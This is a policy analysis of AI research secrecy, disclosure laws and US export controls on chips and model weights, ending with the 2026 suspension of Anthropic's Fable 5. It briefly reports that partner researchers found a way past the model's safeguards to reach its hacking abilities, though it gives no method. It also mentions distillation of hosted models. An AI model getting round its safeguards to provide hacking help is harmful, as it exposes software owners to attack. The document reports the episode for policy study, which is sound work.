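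OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding details of GPT-4: "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Because it gave both reasons for the same omissions, a reader cannot tell whether safety alone would have led the company to withhold anything. OpenAI promised further details to outside parties who could advise on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness. Anyone could read how GPT-2 worked and eventually download it, whereas GPT-4 was offered to paying customers without enough published detail for independent researchers to rebuild it.

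Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, reportedly tightened its publication rules in 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times story in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months before publication, according to passages reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Authors often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing "the transformer papers" now, referring to the 2017 Google work on which nearly all of today's language models are based.

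Most of this comes from unnamed employees. A six-month embargo is also milder than what OpenAI did with GPT-4, because it delays a paper instead of cancelling it. However, outsiders cannot count the papers that researchers never submitted.

The rules may have made it harder for DeepMind to keep its staff. An analysis by Zeki, reported in Fortune (2026), found that DeepMind was losing people to rivals. Of those who left in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers suggest that tighter publication rules had weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. The timing fits Bostrom's account of why companies publish, but the destinations fit it poorly, because OpenAI did not publish everything either. Pay or the wish to work on a particular model could also explain the moves.

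### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, but did not offer it to the public. It gave access to selected organizations, mostly large technology companies and maintainers of widely used software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic published a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests, but withheld the weights and the recipe for training them.

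Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports this restriction better than it supports OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. No technical fix could change the public's trust in written text, so delaying GPT-2 by nine months could do little beyond raising awareness. Mythos finds software flaws, which a patch can remove permanently, so even a short head start helps. How much it helps depends on how fast owners install patches, and a hospital with old machines and few technicians may be slow. An organization outside the chosen group also has to wait for someone else to find its flaws.

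Results from a restricted model can still become public. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in cryptography, at a cost of $100,000, and he quoted from the prompts. Readers could learn what the model had found and roughly how Anthropic had prompted it, but they could not use the model on another target.

### Mathematics from an unreleased model

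OpenAI went further in separating results from the system that produced them. Its August 2026 announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presented solutions to ten problems on which, by the company's account, the main result had not improved for at least a decade. Willison pointed out that OpenAI gave a cost of under $2,000 for each solution, but not how many problems it had spent the same amount on without solving. Without that number, readers cannot estimate how often the model succeeds.

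The announcement also caused a dispute over credit. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Fournier-Facio objected that two recent papers by humans had already advanced one of the problems. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit earlier work properly, and he blamed the company's publicity operation. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results and would make small updates to the paper.

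In September OpenAI claimed more than 100 further solutions to math problems but did not name the problems. Mathematicians complained that they could not check the proofs without seeing them, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton urged AI companies to publish such results promptly and to disclose the model, prompts and computation used. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* calls the group independent but reports that OpenAI formed it.

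On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of related results. It followed the group's advice only in part.

| Information | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| Proofs | All 722 manuscripts; about 42% of the main results also in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof |
| Number of attempts | About 4,000 problems |
| Computation | An estimate: on average, about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro |
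| The model's reasoning | Shortened summaries for 10 of the 372 families |
| Prompts | Not published |
| The model | Neither its name nor a release date |

The count of attempts supplied the main information missing in August. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that some results, including one on the Riemann zeta function, did not follow the standard procedure, so readers can infer little about those results from the average cost.

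Publication exposed errors within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers for years?* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a wrong sign in one argument, and revised 14 others. That left 719, the figure in Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), which also reports the share checked in Lean. This computer check shows that a proof's steps follow from one another, but not that its result is new or important.

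Mathematics is unusually suited to this kind of release because outsiders can check and correct a proof even if the developer keeps the model that wrote it secret. To check a safety claim, such as a claim that a model won't help with a cyberattack, they need access to the model or detailed records of somebody else's tests.

Some of the mathematicians who wrote for or spoke to the press were not grateful. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of its writer who found one paper so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as an editor. The article suggests that OpenAI may have wanted to impress investors before a planned stock market listing, or to distract from an earlier quarrel. Two mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, had accused the company of using their data and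 ideas for its own claimed solution. OpenAI denied the accusation.

That accusation, whether or not it is true, may make other people more secretive. In a passage Willison (2026) quoted in September, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that a mere rumour about someone's project can now trigger "a massive amount of AI-powered effort" to finish it first. A researcher who expects this has good reason to keep promising ideas quiet. Szilard had to plead with physicists to withhold their results in 1939, but fear of losing credit could lead researchers to do so now without being asked.

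### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information, from the sources of training data to the effects of a model after release. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

Some of the latest fall comes from the measure itself. The researchers changed the questions in 2025 and added companies, including xAI, which tied with Midjourney for the lowest score, 14. They also had to collect the information themselves for six companies that had not sent in a report, and companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. But some of the fall reflects reduced disclosure. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ operations, but gave no figure in 2025.

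Companies that release their models' weights varied widely in how much else they disclosed. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 and told users little about the data and work behind their models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

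Training data and computation were among the subjects developers disclosed least. Rivalry could explain both, and legal liability is a further reason to hide data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, and a company that lists its sources makes it easier for others to find grounds for a claim. Most companies reported tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability being tested, so the published scores are harder to interpret.

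### What the law requires

Two recent laws require AI developers to disclose some information. The EU AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

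| | EU AI Act | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must publish | A summary of the content used for training, on an official template | With each new model, its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions |
| Large developers must also publish | No further technical details | A framework for managing catastrophic risks, plus summaries of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them |
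| Officials can see | Architecture, number of parameters, training method, computation, energy use and test results, on request | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of risks from models used inside the company |
| Protection for secrets | Officials must keep the documentation confidential | Developers may black out trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the gaps |

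The EU's AI Act requires developers to record, for regulators rather than the public, most of the information that OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from most of these requirements, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Compared with the EU, California requires much more information about how a company handles danger and much less about how it built its model.

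California's duty to report on a new model begins when the developer makes the model available to others. A company therefore need not publish a report on a model it uses only internally, such as the one that wrote the 722 manuscripts, even if it publishes everything the model writes.

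## Export rules for chip designs and model weights up to 2025

Keeping technical work secret can bring it under US export law. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes and enforces, cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as a circuit layout or the recipe for a manufacturing step.

Most items that fall under the regulations can go to most countries without a licence. Whether an item needs one depends on its entry in the control list kept by BIS, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

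Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing source code to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, known as a deemed export, but releasing object code cannot. A company in Texas might therefore need a licence to show a foreign engineer the source code of a controlled chip-design program, but not to give her the compiled version that runs on her computer. According to the bureau's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not apply to permanent residents or to "protected individuals", a group that includes refugees. It mainly affects people on temporary visas.

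### When publication removes a control

Unclassified technology and software are no longer subject to the regulations once anyone may obtain them and pass them on. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* gives examples such as material in a public library, a talk at an open conference and a file on a public website. An unpublished manuscript also qualifies if the author sends it to editors, reviewers or co-authors, at home or abroad, and intends it to become public on acceptance.

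The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knew that a company could use this exemption to free its own controlled technology from the regulations. When BIS revised the wording, one critic called internet posting a "loophole" because the website might be obscure and the rule did not say how long a file had to stay up. Another warned of intentional abuse. *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (BIS, 2016) still confirmed that published material is outside the regulations, and explained that copyright is not the kind of restriction that keeps a work from counting as published. Model weights under a licence that forbids certain uses but lets anyone pass on copies would therefore probably count as published.

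The exemption has two exceptions. Some encryption software remains controlled after publication, a rule left over from the disputes that Bernstein and Junger took to court. Files that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a gun also remain controlled. BIS can therefore write an exception for a particular kind of file, but the text in force in August 2026 had none for chip layouts or model weights.

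The section on fundamental research, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published* (2024), exempts technology and software arising from research in science, engineering or mathematics even before publication, as long as the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so. The definition is based on Reagan's Directive 189 but does not mention universities or federal money, so a company's research can qualify.

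The exemption ends when the researchers or their employer decide to keep a result proprietary. A result held back under Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on "strategic" papers would presumably be subject to the regulations until the company released it. The company would not necessarily need a licence, because many AI methods have no entry of their own in the control list.

A sponsor may check a paper for patentable ideas or for its own confidential information, and the research remains exempt. Authors may also submit work to the government voluntarily, as cryptographers did with the NSA in the early 1980s, and the work still counts as intended for publication if they release it in line with the review. But the exemption covers only what the research produces. If a chip manufacturer lends a university a controlled file on its production process, the file remains controlled even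 when the students' results are exempt.

Teaching has its own exemption. In 2015 BIS proposed rewording it to cover principles "commonly taught in schools", and 27 commenters objected that this could bring courses with advanced or novel content under export control. BIS went back to the old wording.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's export rules also exempt technology in a published patent or an open patent application. A secrecy order keeps the application closed, so the exemption does not apply.

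A company in Arizona needs a licence to email the layout file for an advanced AI chip to an engineer in Shenzhen, and officials would probably refuse it. But nobody needs a licence if the company puts the file on its public website without conditions on sharing it, even though the same engineer could then download it. The company is unlikely to do this because its competitors could download the file too, so the control depends on the company's wish to protect its trade secrets.

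The definition does not deal with material posted by someone other than its rightful owner, such as a thief. A commenter on the proposed wording pointed this out, and BIS agreed in its final rule of 2016 but left such cases to other laws. Those laws allow the thief to be punished but provide no way to get the file back from the engineer.

### Designs and finished chips

US controls on advanced AI chips began in October 2022. They define a chip by its performance, and the control on technology follows the same definition. BIS calculates a chip's "total processing performance", or TPP, and its performance density roughly as follows:

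TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

The strictest entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), 3A090.a, covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800. One that performs half as many has a TPP of 2,400. If its area is 400 square millimetres, its density is 6 and the strictest entry still applies, but at 800 square millimetres its density is 3 and a looser entry applies. The density test stops companies from avoiding the control by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones.

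The controls cover these chips and the technology and software for them. But BIS left deemed exports out of the AI-chip controls, so American companies could keep foreign engineers working on these designs unless another control applied.

The exemption for published information never applies to a finished chip, because a chip is a physical object. Officials can count chips and limit how many a country receives. They can't ration a design this way, because any number of factories can use one copy, although they still need the machines and skills to do so.

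The rules on finished chips also apply to companies that have never received an American design. A foreign-made item falls under US export rules if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or comes from a plant that depends on them. A Chinese company that designs its own AI chip may therefore be unable to get it from a Taiwanese factory without a US licence, even though the control on designs does not cover the company's own knowledge.

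#### Design software

Chips can have billions of transistors, so engineers lay them out with electronic design automation software, which converts a description of what the chip should do into a layout and checks it for errors. American companies dominate the market for this software, so export controls on it let US officials affect a rival's future designs without possessing or classifying them.

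In August 2022 BIS announced an export control on software specially designed for developing circuits with gate-all-around transistors. A transistor's gate switches the current through a channel on and off. The gate covers three sides of the channel in the previous type, the FinFET, but surrounds it completely in a gate-all-around transistor. This reduces leakage and lets manufacturers make the transistor smaller. The control followed an agreement among the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export rules, so American suppliers were not supposed to lose these sales to companies in other member states.

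This control applied to the next generation of chips. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, used FinFETs, and Chinese engineers could still design chips of that type with American software. BIS says that in December 2024 it added controls on software that can be used to design advanced AI chips.

In May 2025 the government went much further, requiring the main suppliers of design software to get licences for sales to China, including sales of tools for older kinds of chip. It did so through is-informed letters, which impose a licence requirement on a named company without a new public rule. The letters went to Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the German group that owns a large American design-software business. Synopsys told its staff to stop selling in China and withdrew its financial forecast.

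The Commerce Department withdrew the letters at the start of July, less than six weeks after sending the first, as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its restrictions on rare-earth exports. The restriction was too brief to show what a lasting ban would have done, because a chip design takes many months and a customer with a working copy of the software can often continue for a while without updates. The cost to suppliers, however, was immediate. The episode also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic software suppliers, even after the restriction ended.

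#### RISC-V

An instruction set is the list of basic commands that a processor understands, such as "add these two numbers". Software written for one instruction set will run on any chip that follows it. Arm and Intel control the two most widely used sets, but RISC-V, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010, is open, so anyone can download the specification and build a processor without paying for a licence.

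In October 2023 several members of Congress from both parties asked the Biden administration to restrict RISC-V. They feared that Chinese companies were using American help to escape their dependence on American chip technology. Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, wanted to require Americans to obtain an export licence before working with Chinese organizations on RISC-V. The Commerce Department told lawmakers in 2024 that it was reviewing the risks, but no such restriction was in place by the end of 2025.

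The RISC-V specification is the clearest case of hardware knowledge that export rules cannot easily control. It is already public, so it falls under the exemption for published information, and Chinese companies have copies. The organization that maintains it moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, partly because members worried about American trade policy. Gallagher's proposal would instead have applied to future cooperation. That might have slowed some Chinese work, but supporters of RISC-V replied that it would mostly remove Americans from a standard that others would continue to develop.

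RISC-V is less useful than the dispute can make it sound. The specification defines the instructions a processor must carry out, but not how to arrange the transistors that do so. A company using it must still design a fast chip and find a factory able to make it, and controls on design software and manufacturing equipment can interfere with both.

### The 2024 report on open weights

Publication was a more serious problem for model weights than for chip designs, because nobody needs a factory to use weights. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for advice on whether to restrict open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy, reported on the question in July 2024.

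NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of the agency's report, compares three approaches. The government could restrict open weights through a ban on wide distribution, export controls, licences for companies that receive the weights, or a compulsory staged release. It could instead monitor models and build the capacity to respond to danger. Or it could leave open models alone, and perhaps encourage them with subsidies and government purchases.

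The argument for restricting model weights was that they could help hostile states build on American work, and that models trained on biological data might make it easier to develop weapons. NTIA weighed these risks against the value of openness to research. People outside the large companies need the weights to study how a model works, look for bias and test safety methods. Restrictions could also push investment and skilled people to more permissive countries.

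Restrictions might not remove the danger, because other countries could release their own models. A rule based on size could also miss harmful models. People were already using models well below NTIA's 10-billion-parameter threshold for powerful models to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

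NTIA also saw economic benefits in open models, writing that they let less wealthy organizations take part in AI research, reduce a few large developers' control of the market, and let users avoid sending their data to a company that runs the model.

NTIA's report concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions, according to Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for open access to technology. The conclusion rested on the models and evidence of mid-2024, and the report did not find that open weights were safe. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA wanted the government meanwhile to encourage standards, compel audits and disclosures if appropriate, and support research on safety and on high-risk models. NTIA wanted evidence from closed models as well as open ones, and left open the option of restrictions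 if that evidence came to justify them.

Including closed models was the most useful part of this advice. Officials who monitor only open models may find a dangerous ability after thousands of people have downloaded the weights, but if it appears first in a closed model, they have until an open one catches up to decide what to do. The plan therefore depended on closed models staying ahead, and on officials having the access and expertise to test them. NTIA acknowledged that monitoring would be expensive for the government, burden smaller companies, and require secure handling of trade secrets.

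### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the control list. The "4" stands for computers and the "E" for technology.

The rule combined controls on weights with limits on the chips needed to train them. BIS explained that a model's architecture and supporting code were often public, or easier to work out than new weights would be to train. Stolen weights could be "copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously".

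Entry 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. BIS considered the amount of computation a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A developer knows this amount before anyone has tested the model, and officials can check it against the size of the data centre and the length of the training run.

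A fixed computation threshold becomes a less accurate measure of capability as training methods improve. A developer with a method ten times as efficient could train an equally capable model with 10²⁵ operations, and the entry would not cover that model's weights. The figures from Mertens and colleagues suggest that this matters less for the best models, whose performance came mostly from computation, than for models some way behind them. The threshold was therefore better suited to identifying frontier models in 2025 than to restricting access to a given level of capability.

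Developers needed a licence to send covered weights to any country, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries or territories, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Outside those places, BIS wanted the weights stored only under strict security. The rule did not add restrictions on using a model over the internet, so a customer who could not receive the weights might still distil the model.

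The rule also addressed indirect exports. Under its text, reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, American cloud companies were to treat it as a red flag if they were helping certain foreign-based customers train a model that 4E091 would cover. Otherwise, a customer could obtain the finished weights without ever buying a controlled chip.

The chip limits let approved data-centre companies install up to a set amount of computing power in each country that was neither in the allied group nor under the strictest controls. BIS chose amounts that it thought would keep each country's computing power about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. This delay was an explicit aim of the rule, but nobody ever tested whether the rule would have achieved it.

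#### The exemption for open weights

Entry 4E091 did not apply to published weights. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open model, because a hostile government would have little reason to steal a model weaker than one it could download. The scope of the control would therefore shrink each time any developer, including a Chinese laboratory, released a more powerful open model.

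The exemption had little immediate effect. Meta's largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than half the threshold, so the entry would not have covered it even without the exemption. The exemption mattered for larger open models that developers might release later.

Critics objected that it left the most easily copied models uncontrolled. A developer would need a licence to send the weights of a covered model to one bank in Brazil, but not to publish them openly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that open models may also help hostile states keep pace with the United States in some areas of AI research.

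The usual reply is that nobody can recall weights once they are public. A lawyers' column published by Paul, Weiss in July 2026 similarly says that government action after a release will not always work, particularly for open models. This is a good reason not to require licences for files that people already have, but a weaker reason to exempt models that no one has released yet. Because weights cannot be recalled, the decision before publication matters more, and a government could try to require approval at that stage.

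To justify exempting future models as well, BIS argued that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of open weights outweighed their risks. That judgment could change as models became more capable. Requiring approval to publish weights would also face the constitutional objections to prior restraint, and would not stop developers in other countries. In practice, the exemption relied on commercial interest to keep the best American weights private. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model seldom wants to give it away, but one trying to catch up with the leaders may.

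#### Rescission

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with its main provisions until 15 May. On 13 May the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. No exporter therefore ever needed a licence for model weights under 4E091, and the rule provides no evidence on whether such controls prevent theft or slow a competitor.

The announcement left the rule's text in the regulations. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* reported that BIS had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule but had not yet published the formal notice of rescission. Exporters therefore had to rely on a press release for assurance that they could ignore the rule. BIS promised a replacement but did not say when it would come or what it would contain.

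The new administration wanted American open models to spread. In August 2025, after OpenAI released two of them, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that policymakers had been debating a ban a year earlier, but that the government now wanted the United States to export the best open models. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* interpreted this as opposition to export controls on them. A letter published by Microsoft (2026) argued that open weights increase competition and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. American open models can also keep foreign companies from building on Chinese ones, and a licence requirement would put that benefit at risk.

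Closed weights remained subject to the general export rules, but no entry specific to them was enforced. In June 2026, officials restricted two of Anthropic's models through a Commerce Department directive.

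## United States controls on frontier models in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. In it, he asked developers to cooperate voluntarily and gave agencies 60 days to design a review of powerful models before release. Under the order, a developer could ask whether a model still in development counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give officials access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and choose those partners with the government.

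An earlier draft of the order called for 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The final order also states that its review section does not authorize mandatory licences or approvals for model releases, so officials would need another law to stop a release.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to several possible gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, the agencies could define "covered" models too narrowly, and 30 days could be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new funding. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubted whether the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies in charge, could carry out its role after the administration cut the agency's staff by a third.

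The order directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies would look for software flaws, confirm them and get patches to the people who need them. Early access to a strong model should help defenders most in this work. But the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting model details and threat data in federal systems gives attackers a better target.

On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to give agency staff broad access to the most advanced models.

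### The Fable and Mythos directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It was in the same class as Mythos, the model the company had withheld from the public in April, but had extra safeguards meant to make it suitable for general use. The American and British governments reviewed it before release, according to the policy institute CEPA.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, but not lawful permanent residents.

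Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that hundreds of millions of people had been given access to the model. Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that officials had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

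Is-informed letters are private, so outsiders at first had only Anthropic's description to go on. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the letter removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, but he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios could not establish how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns.

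Anthropic later announced that the government had lifted the restrictions on both models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff in key test for AI boom*. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the shutdown lasted nineteen days, which puts its end around 1 July.

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same restrictions, without receiving a letter. It showed its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government and, at officials' request, released it first to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). De Mooy says the restricted period lasted two weeks.

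### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

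Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it knows of no precedent for using section 744.22 against every foreign person regardless of country. The letter's licence requirement covered even foreign persons with no link to military intelligence.

Both provisions also apply only if something has been exported. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things officials might have been trying to control.

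| What officials treat as the export | Who would need a licence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can get at them | Customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive such answers | The letter named the models, without saying which answers or which controlled items |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS had not treated remote use of software as an export |

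He thinks the weights fit the law best. But a control on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary customers, and it might have locked out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the weakness.

#### The hosted reply

Suppose a developer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarize a contract. Her request goes to computers that Anthropic controls, and a page of text comes back. She never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

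Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such an exchange is not a "release" of the model's technology. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the bureau's website in June.

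In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Its passage suggests that members did not think BIS already had this power.

The government will probably cite distillation in response. If a customer can collect enough replies to train a copy of the model, then together the replies reveal something about it, even though each one reveals very little. Anthropic would have trouble dismissing this danger, since it has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this.

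A Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code. A skilled engineer can slowly reconstruct part of a program's source code from its object code, yet BIS excludes object code from the deemed-export rule. The essay argues that a model's answers likewise should not count as a controlled release just because laborious extraction is possible.

The exclusion applies to foreign nationals inside the United States, so the comparison hardly applies to the developer in Toronto. The exclusion also exists because BIS wrote it into the rules, and BIS has written none for model outputs. But distillation requires a great many answers, so the danger would more easily justify limiting bulk use than requiring a licence for a single question.

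#### Other routes

Rozenshtein raises the possibility that an individual answer could itself be controlled technology, for example if it helps someone build a controlled hacking tool. Release would not be in dispute, because the user receives the answer. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter did not mention particular outputs or the items they might help build, and that an answer the model has not yet written is again only potential access.

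The same essay suggests that Anthropic might be able to rely on the exemption for published software. This argument seems weak, because the exemption requires that people outside the company be able to obtain a copy and pass it on. Many people could use Fable 5, but none of them could obtain a copy.

Treasury sanctions were another option, because sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the emergency-powers law behind them bars controls on "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

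BIS could also have put the models on its public control list. The list's January 2025 entry for model weights was no longer in use, but Mayer Brown points to a holding category, 0Y521, in which BIS could publish a control based on technical features. Every developer would then know which features worried the government, whereas other developers learned very little from a letter to one company.

#### The lawsuit

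The only challenge to reach court came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company that sells software to lawyers. It sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. Legion had been building Fable 5 into products that draft documents and manage cases, and it employed developers working from Canada. Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also argued that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

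Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Its law firm confirmed the dismissal in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). As a result, no judge decided whether a hosted model's reply can be an export, and BIS can make the same claim again.

A short restriction is hard to test in court because the government can impose it in an afternoon and withdraw it before a judge has considered the case. Anthropic chose to negotiate. Lutnick could still change the list of approved users, so the company had good reason to avoid antagonizing him.

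#### No interagency review

In July members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about the letter. He answered that it had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licences, but Kessler said that BIS does not necessarily follow that process for an is-informed letter.

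This makes it easier to impose a licence requirement than to decide on a licence application. The usual justification is speed, since a dangerous shipment may leave within days, but fewer people check the reasoning. Officials from another department might have asked how a company could block foreign users without blocking everyone.

Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path set out in the June order. The order disclaims compulsory licensing, and Lutnick's letter rested on a different law. But a developer deciding whether to take part in the voluntary review has to consider both the order and the letter.

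### The security case and its critics

According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, the government's case began with a warning from a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. Its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and officials feared that this gave access to the model's hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing working attacks. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it imposed the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

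Amazon's involvement makes the warning somewhat more credible, because Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown. However, Amazon also develops its own models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Kessler would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. He told the committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

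If officials were right about the severity, they had a case for acting quickly. Hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and an attacker could do damage within hours of learning how to get past its safeguards. A shutdown would also work because Anthropic hosted the model, whereas it could not stop people from running weights they had already downloaded.

Anthropic disputed the severity of the bypass. It said that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a method that broadly unlocked its hacking abilities. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such methods, so applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

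Neither side published enough for outsiders to settle the dispute. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and it based its defence partly on a report it believed, but did not know, officials had used. Lutnick's second letter did not explain what had changed. One cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings sided with Anthropic and said that, if the aim was national defence, the order "just scored an own goal", according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*.

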